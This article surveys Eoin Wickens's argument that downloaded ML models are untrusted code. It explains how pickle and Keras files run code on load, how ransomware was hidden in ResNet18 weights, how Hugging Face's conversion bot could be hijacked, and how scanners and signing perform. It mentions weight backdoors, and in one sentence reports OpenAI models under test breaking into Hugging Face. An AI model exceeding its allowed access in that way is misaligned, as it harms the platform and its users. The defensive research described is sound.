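# Eoin Wickens's views on securing the machine learning supply chain

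## Why Wickens treats a model file as untrusted code

Eoin Wickens is an Irish security researcher who studies attacks on machine learning systems, especially the risks of building on models made by others. He is Director of Threat Intelligence at HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI. He took a computer science degree at Cork Institute of Technology and first worked in malware analysis, taking hostile programs apart to learn what they do, according to The Enterprisers Project's author profile, *Eoin Wickens*. While a threat researcher at BlackBerry, he helped write a book on Cobalt Strike, an intrusion tool popular with both criminals and professional testers. BlackBerry's event page, *Finding Beacons in the Dark*, lists him as a speaker with Tom Bonner, who also later joined HiddenLayer. Since 2022, Wickens has written and lectured on the machine learning supply chain, meaning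 the third-party data, models, software and services that an AI system depends on. His central claim is that a model downloaded from the internet should be treated with as much suspicion as an unknown program.

Wickens rarely makes the case alone. He shares credit for his main technical article and talk on it with Bonner and Marta Janus, and his employer, HiddenLayer, publishes further pieces as a company. HiddenLayer also profits if people accept the conclusion. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported the company's latest funding round in September 2026. But less of the case rests on HiddenLayer's word than one might expect, because the makers of the file formats document much of the behaviour themselves.

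### What a downloaded model contains

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and applies a fixed function $f$ to the sum:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Training is the search for weights that make the network give useful answers. It can take a great deal of data and computing time, but the result is mostly a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can use it without repeating the search. A pre-trained model is one that somebody else has trained and shared. People publish and download these models on model hubs, the best known of which is Hugging Face.

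In a February 2023 interview, CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?*, Wickens explained that pre-trained models are attractive because they save users the money, time and processing capacity that training takes. He likened the community around shared models to open-source software. The security consultancy Trail of Bits pointed out in *Never a dill moment* (March 2021) that publishers have their own motive for sharing, since they can give a model away and still keep private the data and algorithms that produced it.

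To share a model, its maker saves it from memory to a file (serialization), and the person who downloads it loads it back into memory (deserialization). The file has to record the number of layers and the shape of each one, as well as the weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, packs a model into a Zip archive that stores the weights in large blocks. The archive also contains a small file that directs the rebuilding of each layer, and the security problem lies in that file.

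### The argument, premise by premise

Wickens has never laid the argument out formally, but his articles and interviews supply all of its parts.

1. Many formats for saving models carry instructions as well as numbers.
2. Loading such a file carries the instructions out, with the privileges of whoever loads it.
3. People who download models rarely check them.
4. Therefore a downloaded model calls for the handling one would give to unknown code.

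The conclusion depends only on the first two premises, because a model that contains instructions would still be a program even if everybody inspected every model. The premise about checking makes the conclusion more urgent.

*Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022) lists sixteen model formats and marks nine as having some means of running code when loaded. Wickens said in the CyberWire interview that "models can be hijacked and code can be inserted in them."

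A program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it, and so do a model's instructions. Wickens considers who that user is. In *Models Always Lie*, a 2024 episode of the mnemonic security podcast, he suggested that companies might come to regard the data scientist as "an incredibly privileged user", comparable to a system administrator. Data scientists handle large volumes of sensitive data and work in the environment from which finished models go out to customers. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) had already illustrated the point with a video in which a hijacked model on Amazon's SageMaker service steals training data from badly configured cloud storage.

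The evidence on whether users check models is weaker. Wickens told CyberWire only that the sharing of models had brought "a little bit of, I suppose, lax scrutiny". Bonner went further in the same interview, saying that data scientists are used to downloading a model and loading it without any security checks. Neither man gave a figure. The academic paper *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, which comes from outside their company, offers some support. It describes a setting in Hugging Face's software that lets a model fetch and run code from elsewhere as it loads, and reports that programmers often set it permanently to "on". This suggests that loading models without checks is a habit, but doesn't show how common it is.

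When the interviewer asked Wickens whether a tampered model resembled a tampered software project on GitHub, he answered, "I think it's very similar to your traditional supply chain attack." He said such attacks were as dangerous as the traditional kind, but no more dangerous. In their article, Wickens, Janus and Bonner advise loading downloaded models only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access to the rest of the machine.

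### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it for the small file that directs the rebuilding of a model. A pickle file is a short program that Python runs on a very simple virtual machine each time somebody loads the file.

The machine reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps its values on a stack, a pile that it adds to and takes from at the top. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the pile, and others gather the top few items into a list. When the machine reaches the stop instruction, the value on top of the pile is the finished object. Janus, Bonner and Wickens put the number of different instructions at about 70 in the slides for *Malice in Chains*, their 2024 talk for the CanSecWest security conference.

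Nearly all of the machine's 70 instructions are harmless. Trail of Bits noted that the machine could reasonably be taken for safe, because it cannot branch, loop or even do arithmetic. The danger comes from three instructions that can import outside code and a fourth that calls it. Python programs need these instructions to restore many saved things other than numbers and text. To restore a date, for example, the machine imports the Python date class named in the file, then calls it with the value stored there.

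By default, the machine does not restrict what a file can import. The file can name a function that executes operating system commands as easily as the one that makes dates, and the machine will call it with whatever values the file supplies. The machine's own limited instructions don't restrict what that function can do, because it runs in full Python. Trail of Bits added that importing a module can be enough to run code, since Python executes the module's code when it imports it.

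All this happens during loading, before anyone queries the model, and the model may work perfectly afterwards. A function call is not suspicious in itself. A legitimate PyTorch model contains many, because PyTorch calls its own functions to rebuild each block of weights.

### Three meanings of "models are code"

The best-known slogans for this position are not Wickens's own. Janus wrote in *Malice in Chains*, the abstract for the same talk, that models "are essentially code", and HiddenLayer titled a 2023 article *Machine Learning Models are Code*. The phrase can mean that loading a model file runs code chosen by whoever made the file, in a general-purpose language such as Python. It can also mean that the model is itself a program, built from its framework's operations, which run when somebody uses the model. A third meaning is that the weights determine what the model does, so whoever sets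 them controls its behaviour much as a programmer would. These are separate claims, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

On whether a file can run code, the team's answers shifted between the 2022 article and the 2024 slides.

| Format | Wickens and colleagues, 2022 | Janus and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn) | Yes | Yes, through four instructions |
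| HDF5 (Keras) | Yes | Yes, through Lambda layers |
| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | No | Not directly, but operations can read and write files |
| ONNX | Yes | None so far, but directory traversal |
| Safetensors | No | None in the format itself |

Like a pickle file, a model saved with Keras, a library that runs on top of Google's TensorFlow, can run code when it is loaded. Keras lets a model's author add a Lambda layer, which can contain any Python function. HiddenLayer found that Keras stores this function in the model file as compiled Python and decodes it on loading. The company considered the HDF5 container itself fairly secure and attributed the vulnerability to Lambda layers. When its researchers added one to a test model, loading the model was enough to run their code. Keras had by then introduced a safe mode that refuses Lambda layers, but the method still worked in the release HiddenLayer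 tested. JFrog, another security company, later reported a way to bypass the safe mode.

SavedModel differs in that it stores no Python, only a graph of TensorFlow operations. But TensorFlow's security notes include the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", and some operations can read a file, write a file or list the contents of a folder. They run when somebody uses the model, with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. HiddenLayer built one small model that returned the contents of a secret text file and another that wrote a new file to disk. The "no" of 2022 was correct in the narrow sense that writing a file is not running code, but someone who can overwrite a script that the computer will later run has gained almost as much.

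HiddenLayer reported this to Google, which replied that it did not meet the threshold for a security bug and that users should run untrusted models in a sandbox. Neither company disputes the facts, but they disagree about who should act on them. HiddenLayer answered that not everyone will bother with a sandbox, which returns to the premise about users.

The two documents contradict each other on ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The 2022 article gives no reason for its "yes". The 2024 slides report a narrower weakness, directory traversal, in which a file path inside the model points outside its intended folder to files the model should not access. The later answer is the better guide, though the slide qualifies it with "so far". It comes from the same three people after further work on the formats, and it is more consistent with Trail of Bits, who in 2021 named ONNX as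 one way to avoid pickle.

The remaining files, such as those in Hugging Face's Safetensors format, hold weights and nothing executable. Only the claim about behaviour applies to them. An attacker can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, which HiddenLayer treats separately from malicious code in the file. A backdoored model does its damage through its answers, and it cannot open a file or start a program unless somebody has connected those answers to something that can. The weights also need a description of the network from somewhere else, and if that description is downloaded code, it carries the same risk as a model file that contains code.

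The rule that a model is untrusted code is literally true of pickle files and of Keras files with Lambda layers. It is true of SavedModel files within the limits of what TensorFlow's operations can do. For bare weights the rule is closer to an analogy, which is useful only if nobody concludes that a sandbox will catch a bad answer.

### The ransomware demonstration of December 2022

Researchers often prove that a flaw can run code by using it to open the calculator. Wickens and colleagues used ransomware, a program that locks up a victim's files and demands payment, because they hoped a destructive result would make a stronger impression on the people responsible for security. They hid the ransomware in the weights of ResNet18, a small image classifier whose weights take up about 44 MB, and put instructions in the pickle file to recover and start it.

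The hiding place exists because of how computers store fractions. Most models keep each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. The lowest of those 23 bits barely affect the weight's value. The team's example starts with a weight of −0.0078125. Setting all 23 digit bits to one almost doubles its size, to about −0.0156. Setting only the lowest eight to one gives about −0.0078127, a change of about 0.003 per cent.

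Such changes leave a surprising amount of room. Each of ResNet18's largest layers holds

$$512 \times 512 \times 3 \times 3 = 2{,}359{,}296$$

weights. Eight bits make a byte, so taking over the lowest eight bits of every weight in one layer yields 2,359,296 bytes, about 2.4 MB, out of the 9.4 MB that the layer occupies. That figure is a ceiling. The demonstration itself used three bits per weight, which gives room for about 885 kB and alters each weight far less, by at most a thirty-sixth of the eight-bit maximum.

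Wickens and his colleagues say that a model altered in this way loses very little accuracy, citing an earlier paper, *EvilModel*. They publish no before-and-after scores for their own ResNet18. The arithmetic makes the claim plausible, and the attack hardly depends on it, since the ransomware starts before the model classifies any pictures. In the team's video, PyTorch loads the altered file on a test machine, and a sample of Quantum, a ransomware family from 2021, begins to run.

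Hiding ransomware in a model's weights makes it harder to detect but does not make it run. Some program has to collect the hidden bytes and run them, and here the pickle file supplied that program. The team acknowledges that the hiding works on weights from most libraries, while automatic execution is "a little more tricky to achieve". If the team had moved its altered weights into a file without instructions, the ransomware would have remained inert, as a couple of million slightly inaccurate numbers. An attacker who cared less about detection could leave the weights alone and rely on the pickle file for everything.

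Bonner told CyberWire that an attacker would need little skill to repeat the exercise, because tools for both parts were already circulating.

### An old weakness

The danger was already known. The manual page for Python's *pickle* warns near the top: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." Bonner estimated that the warning had been there for about ten years. Trail of Bits had described the import-and-call route in 2021 and released Fickling, a free tool for examining pickle files. It had also raised its concerns with the maintainers of PyTorch, who replied that users must make sure for themselves that a third party's model is trustworthy. Wickens, Janus and Bonner mention the Trail of Bits article in their introduction. A critic could fairly describe the ransomware demonstration as publicity for a young company.

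Wickens and his co-authors would accept the word "publicity", since they wrote in the spirit of "raising awareness". A few months later, HiddenLayer said that some of these attacks were known only to "a select few developers and security professionals" and that it meant to make them better known to the people who use models every day. On this view, a warning in a programming manual does not protect people who never read it. Bonner complained that most security software did not inspect models closely either, so careless users had no second line of defence. Wickens said more mildly that a new technology "tends to race on ahead of security consideration". In 2024 he told the mnemonic security podcast that much of the tooling had come from people in universities with no experience of secure development in industry, and he did not blame them for it.

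This evidence of neglect still comes mostly from people who sell the remedy. Academics without that interest have since reached a similar view of the risk. In *Position*, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the open exchange of models has significant supply-chain problems and that attackers have already exploited some of them. The most telling evidence is a change to PyTorch. Its maintainers left the matter to users in 2021, but from version 2.6 the software loads only weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour. PyTorch's notice, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls the previous default "inherently unsafe" and cites an attack by an intern at ByteDance as a recent example. The change broke programs that had worked before, which maintainers usually avoid if they think a warning has been enough.

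It also makes the "yes" beside pickle in the 2022 list out of date. By default, current versions of PyTorch refuse the arbitrary imports that the ransomware demonstration relied on. But the restricted loader still has to read untrusted files, and it has had flaws of its own. OSV's *PyTorch*, an advisory in a public vulnerability database, described a way to run code despite the restriction. A 2026 bug report at Debian, the Linux distribution, records another flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code.

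## Safer file formats and the risks of model-sharing sites

PyTorch's restricted loader still has to read a program and determine which parts to allow. Hugging Face took a different approach in September 2022 with Safetensors, a file format that contains no instructions. Wickens and his colleagues at HiddenLayer endorse the format. They object mainly to the service Hugging Face built to convert models to it, because that service had to open the unsafe files first.

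### What Safetensors leaves out

A Safetensors file begins with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and lists each block of weights with its name, shape, type of number and position in the file. Everything after the header is weights. The ResNet18 layer from the ransomware demonstration, for example, has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights of four bytes each. Its header entry would give those four dimensions, along with a start and an end position that satisfy

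$$\text{end} - \text{start} = 4 \times 512 \times 512 \times 3 \times 3 = 9{,}437{,}184 \text{ bytes}$$

To load the layer, a program copies those bytes into memory and arranges them in the right shape. An attacker can put bad numbers in the file, but it has no place to name a function for the computer to call. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) adds that the header cannot exceed 100 MB, a limit that stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

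Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the software that reads and writes Safetensors files. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings and rated none high severity. They singled out one finding, that the software ignored any data after the last block of weights. An attacker could append a second file there, so that one program would read a harmless Safetensors model while another would read a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built working examples of such files, and Hugging Face changed the software to reject them.

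HiddenLayer's researchers wrote in 2024 that Safetensors "does what it says on the tin" and that, to the best of their knowledge, it was safe to load. Their reservations were that a Safetensors file can still carry a backdoor in its weights and that someone has to convert all the existing models in other formats.

### The conversion service

Hugging Face offered a free service that converted PyTorch models to Safetensors. A user typed in the name of a repository, the folder that holds a model's files on the site. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, loaded it and saved the weights in the new format. It then sent the repository a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. These requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

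In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how an attacker could take over the conversion service using only a malicious model. Wickens wrote the article with Kasimir Schulz, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) and Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (2024).

The service extracted the weights from a pickle file by loading it without restrictions, which ran any code inside. That code ran in the same environment that held the access token the service used to act as SFconvertbot. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public repository, including one they didn't own.

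An attacker with the token could have sent a doctored model to any repository on the site under the bot's name. To the owner, it would have looked like a security improvement from an official account, and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading the millions of numbers in a model. The attacker could also have altered the running converter so that it changed other people's models. Users who wanted to convert a private repository had to enter their own token, which the attacker could have stolen to reach their private models and data.

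Wickens and Schulz tested some of these steps on the live service and others only on copies.

| Step | Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run code by submitting a model | Own copy, then the live service | Worked |
| Contact an outside computer from the service | Live service | Worked |
| Take the bot's token | Not attempted | They saw in the code where the service kept it |
| Change the converter for later users | An imitation they built on Hugging Face | The change survived a page refresh |
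| Tamper with somebody else's model | Not attempted | None |

The first two results establish a serious flaw. The claim about later users is weaker because the imitation contained only a function that printed a greeting, though it ran on the same kind of hosting as the real converter. The researchers wondered whether somebody had already compromised the service, but offered no evidence of it. They wrote that they did not take the token and that they stopped once they had confirmed the flaw.

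They gave several figures for how far an attack might have spread. The bot had made 42,657 contributions. Microsoft and Google, which hosted 905 models between them, had each accepted its changes to some of their repositories. Among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with an accepted conversion had been downloaded a total of 16,342,855 times in the previous month. These figures measure the bot's reach rather than the number of compromised models, and the 905 includes models that the bot never touched.

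In its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, HiddenLayer told users who had entered a token that they were "liable to have had their token stolen". This went further than its researchers' study, which shows only that a thief could have stolen them.

The researchers also wrote that owners widely accepted the bot's changes "without dispute". Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that many models had moved to Safetensors through the bot, but that most developers ignored its pull requests. That would have limited an attack that depended on owners accepting the changes. But users could sometimes load a malicious file that the owner had not accepted. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* records a change to Transformers, Hugging Face's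 library for loading models. If a user asked for a Safetensors version that a repository lacked, the library would look for an open pull request containing one and use that.

In their 2023 audit of Safetensors, Dahlgren and colleagues had warned Hugging Face that when the conversion script loaded a malicious model, the model could run code on the machine doing the conversion. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own site. They recommended adding a warning in the short term, and either restricting loading or removing the script in the long term. Hugging Face added the warning, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The public announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reported no critical flaw leading to code execution and did not mention the converter.

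When someone runs the script on their own computer, the warning advises them to use the hosted service instead if they distrust the file. This is sensible for the individual, since any malicious code then runs on someone else's machine. But in early 2024 that machine also held the bot's token, so the advice directed suspicious files to where they could do the most damage.

HiddenLayer said it had contacted Hugging Face before publication, but neither its article nor The Hacker News' report includes a reply. By March 2026, Hugging Face's converter was loading files in PyTorch's restricted mode, as the auditors had recommended three years earlier. The service is still running. Conversion can be risky elsewhere, too. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers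 that could run an attacker's code when a user converted a malicious model.

Later in 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to credentials stored with applications on Spaces, the platform that also hosts the converter, and revoked some tokens, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. Nothing links that incident to the converter. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face itself, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI* (2026). That attack adds weight to the worry that one hub is a single point of failure for everyone who downloads from it.

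### How much pickle remains

Wickens and Schulz called pickle the most common format on Hugging Face as of 2023. That is changing, though the available counts cover different groups of models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these came from repositories that also offered a Safetensors version, so many of these users may never have loaded the pickle.

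In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3 per cent. The earlier figure of 45 per cent includes old models, so the difference between the two does not measure a one-year fall in pickle's share. Probably, most people who publish popular new models now avoid pickle, while a large stock of older files stays in use. Hugging Face describes Safetensors as the default on its hub and is working with PyTorch's developers to build it into PyTorch.

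*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of Safetensors adoption, at 6.6 per cent of models. Popular models probably get more maintenance than the rest, which may explain part of the gap.

For the remaining pickle files, the main protection is PyTorch's restricted loader, now the default, which allows a short list of functions that PyTorch needs and blocks everything else. Kellas and colleagues compared that list with the contents of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4 per cent, at least one model used a function that the loader blocks. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

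A user who meets such a refusal can add functions to the list, but has to judge which ones are safe. Some library developers have made the choice for their users. For example, flair's developers switched the restriction off in the text-analysis library's own loading function because their models would not load otherwise. Somebody who loads a flair model with the latest PyTorch therefore gets the old behaviour, perhaps without knowing it. Even where the restriction is on, the flaws described earlier have weakened it.

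### Malicious models found in public

Wickens's argument is about what a model file can do and doesn't establish how often anyone has done it. HiddenLayer's first evidence on that question came within weeks of the ransomware demonstration, in *Pickle Files* (2022), which describes three malicious pickles that had appeared in public repositories that year. Each contained a small program that would let a remote attacker control the computer, and each connected to an internet address that HiddenLayer associated with other malware. The company said it could not be sure anyone had used them in a real attack. One had the file name of a website icon, so it may never have posed as a model.

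HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023), which the company's author page lists among Wickens's work, describes three more finds. Two were small PyTorch models that tried to hand over control of the machine, but only to addresses on the same computer or a private network, which suggests a security exercise. The third file hid its final program in the weights of a model nested inside another model. The program displayed a message telling the user to check files properly next time. Somebody had uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, about half an hour after making it. HiddenLayer thought the author was probably testing whether those products would detect it. None of them detected any of the three files.

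So the early cases show that people were experimenting with the technique and that ordinary antivirus software missed it, but they are poor evidence that anyone fell victim to it. The same doubt applies to later finds. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a report on models that security researchers flagged in 2024, notes that many seemed to come from a South Korean research network and may have been made by security researchers themselves.

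Larger counts suggest that dangerous files are a small share of the total. Hugging Face's own scanner had results for 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied. It labelled 21 of them unsafe, about 0.2 per cent, and Qin and colleagues appear to treat even those as false alarms in their tests. A research project called MalHug found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. These are small numbers for a site that hosted 2.7 million models by April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), but Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

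*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from a broader list of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the flagged share is at most about 1.2 per cent. A flag does not prove that somebody planted malware in a file, since it may just mean that the file has an unsafe feature.

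Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1 per cent, across more than 5,000 code repositories. Nguyen and colleagues examined how this code typically handled the models and found no step that verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use. This supports Wickens and Bonner's premise that people rarely check what they download, for which they had offered only their impressions. The evidence is limited, however, because a developer might inspect a model by hand and leave no trace in the code.

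The best evidence of a criminal attack on ordinary users is the malware HiddenLayer found in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. The company's summary dates the find to 7 May 2025, but the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2026, because HiddenLayer's site lists the report with its newest research. NHIMG's *Trending Hugging Face repos and infostealer loaders* reports that the repository copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and had more than 244,000 downloads before its removal. The repository delivered a Windows program that stole passwords and other secrets from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. It is unknown how many of the downloads led to an infection.

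### Code that comes with the weights

The malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter arrived through a loader script, a separate program in the same repository as the model. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because a repository can store its weights in the safest format available and still include instructions to run another program.

A repository may legitimately include code, since a new network design may need code that Transformers does not yet contain. The library is supposed to fetch this code only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Someone who leaves the setting off and downloads only Safetensors files might reasonably expect to be safe.

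That expectation proved wrong in 2026. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reported a flaw that let an attacker hide instructions in a model's configuration file, the short text file that describes the network. The instructions ran when a user loaded the model in the standard way, even with remote code switched off. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 of Transformers, according to SecurityBrief US.

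In September, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described a related weakness in a Transformers function (Kemerer, 2026). The function downloaded code from a repository and saved it to the user's computer before checking whether the user had agreed to trust it. No patch was available at the time, and Kemerer advised against using the function with untrusted repositories.

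## What scanning and signing can show about a model

A safer file format limits what a model can do when it loads. But many models still come in other formats, and even a Safetensors file may not come from the person named on its page. Wickens and his colleagues also recommend scanning and signing models. Scanning means inspecting a file for malicious content before loading it. Signing means the model's maker attaches a cryptographic signature, which lets users check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

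HiddenLayer sells scanning and has helped develop free software for signing. On the company's website, Pearcy (2025) argues in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that organisations need both, and directs readers to HiddenLayer's Model Scanner. Wickens has talked openly about his employer's products, though the one he described on the mnemonic security podcast filters what goes into and out of language models. He added "don't take it from me" after telling the host that HiddenLayer was unusually well placed to advise companies.

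### How a scanner recognises dangerous code

Wickens wrote a scanning rule, dated September 2022, and published it with the ransomware demonstration. It uses YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe patterns for a program to search for. The rule checks a file's first and last bytes to confirm that it is a pickle. It then searches for the names of Python modules that can run commands or other code, and for the name of a dangerous function within ten or twenty bytes of the module's name. A few more patterns cover other warning signs, such as a command to install new software.

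Requiring the two names to be close together reduces false alarms. The word "open" could appear in any file, but if it comes just after the name of Python's built-in module, the file probably imports the function for opening files. The scan is safe because it reads the file without loading it.

Such a rule is limited by its list of functions. Python comes with many functions, other installed software adds more, and nobody can list every one that an attacker might use. When Wickens and colleagues tried to build a malicious model, Trail of Bits' tool Fickling flagged their first attempts, so they searched Python's standard library until they found a function that Fickling did not recognise. They reported the omission before publishing, and Wickens's rule includes that function.

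Lists also cause false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions and a scanner that checks only names cannot tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives the example of a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but Hugging Face's Transformers library also uses it in a settings file that it saves automatically.

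Wickens and his co-authors also tried to detect data hidden in a model's weights. One of their measures was entropy, which describes how unpredictable data are. For a bit that equals one with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a bit reaches its maximum of 1 when $p = 1/2$, as with a fair coin. The lowest bits of trained weights are already close to that maximum. Ordinary program text is more regular. In the usual encoding of English letters, for instance, the first bit of every byte is zero, so it has no entropy. Hiding such text in the weights can therefore leave a trace. Encrypted data looks random, so hiding it changes the statistics very little.

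The team had "limited success", mostly with unencrypted scripts, and concluded that the best approach was to scan for code that runs on loading. This makes sense for their own attack, which depended on code in the pickle file.

### How often scanners are wrong

Wickens and his co-authors published no error rates for the rule, but academics have since measured them for other tools. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 252 harmless pickle models and 84 malicious ones. The scanner ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, searches a file for functions on a fixed list. ModelTracer loads the model and watches for a few suspicious requests to the operating system. The loaders were PyTorch's own and PickleBall, which the researchers built. PickleBall uses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions a genuine model of that kind needs,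 and blocks the rest.

Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier, SafePickle, on how often each pickle instruction occurs in a file, ignoring function names. They collected 727 files from Hugging Face, converted the pickles to readable Python, and labelled 79 of the files malicious.

| Tool | Test collection | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 336 models (2025) | 10.7% | 6.3% |
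| ModelTracer | 336 models (2025) | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 336 models (2025) | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | 336 models (2025) | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | 727 files (2026) | 0% | 100% |
| PickleScan | 727 files (2026) | 2.5% | 100% |
| Fickling | 727 files (2026) | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program | 727 files (2026) | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| SafePickle | 727 files (2026) | 12.5% | 3.1% |

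The restricted loaders' strict lists blocked every malicious model, but also many harmless ones. In Kellas and colleagues' test, ModelScan missed nine malicious models. Five used functions not on its list, three fetched their harmful part only while loading, and one made the scanner stop early.

The true miss rate may be higher, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from earlier scanning projects and so could not include malware that those projects had overlooked. The researchers built the other two to get past scanners.

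SafePickle's results need more caution. The paper's headline figure is an F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed detections and false alarms. It gives SafePickle 90 per cent and the best existing scanner 63 per cent. However, SafePickle's score appears to average the results for malicious and harmless files, while most of the scanners' scores count only the malicious ones. SafePickle's error rates fit a test on 16 malicious files, of which it caught 14, and 130 harmless ones, of which it wrongly rejected four. Scored like the scanners, it would get

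$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 14}{2 \times 14 + 4 + 2} \approx 0.82$$

That is still better than the scanners, but the classifier did worse on unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93 per cent of the malicious models but also rejected 39 per cent of the harmless ones.

The two papers also disagree about ModelScan. Ohayon and colleagues report that it rejected every harmless model in PickleBall's collection, while Kellas and colleagues found that it rejected 6.3 per cent of them. Ohayon's team counted any issue the tool reported as a detection, which may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is more plausible, since a scanner that rejected everything would be of little use to Hugging Face.

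Even at that lower rate, most alarms are false when malicious files are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 files are malicious, close to the share that Hugging Face's scanner flagged in the sample described earlier. At the error rates Kellas and colleagues measured, ModelScan would catch about 18 of them and raise about 630 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in thirty would be real. This roughly matches the finding by Ohayon and colleagues that about 98 per cent of "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are wrong. Users who see so many false warnings may well start to ignore them.

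### Wickens and the signing project

In their 2022 article, Wickens and his co-authors advised people who produce models to consider signing them "to spot tampering and corruption", but gave no details. By 2024, Wickens was working on a way to do it. Asked for predictions on the mnemonic podcast, he named model signing and provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who made a model and from what. He compared signing a model to signing a Windows program. He said that people who use a third party's model need to be able to ask "where did this model come from?" and prove the answer.

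The work was done under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that supports security projects for free software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the tool in April 2025 and named Wickens as a co-lead, alongside two people from NVIDIA. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signatures, so that other software could also create and check them.

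Wickens also contributed to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). He was not one of the paper's editors. These are joint documents that do not show which ideas were his.

### How signing works

A model usually consists of several files, so the tool signs a list of them. It first computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool then writes each file's path and hash into a manifest. With $H$ for the hash function, the manifest for $n$ files is

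$$M = \big((\text{path}_1, H(\text{file}_1)), \ldots, (\text{path}_n, H(\text{file}_n))\big)$$

The signer uses a private key to compute a signature on $M$. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make it. The tool stores the signature and manifest in a separate file and leaves the model unchanged, so the method works with any model format.

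To verify a model, a user first decides whose signature to accept. The tool checks that the signature belongs to that identity and is valid for the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

Suppose a model has three files and an attacker has changed one of them. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters; a real hash in the common SHA-256 system has 64.

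| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| config.json | 9c07 | e35b |
| tokenizer.json | 71d2 | 71d2 |

Verification fails because the configuration file does not match, even though the weights are intact. This matters because a configuration file can be as dangerous as a pickle file, as the 2026 flaw in Transformers showed.

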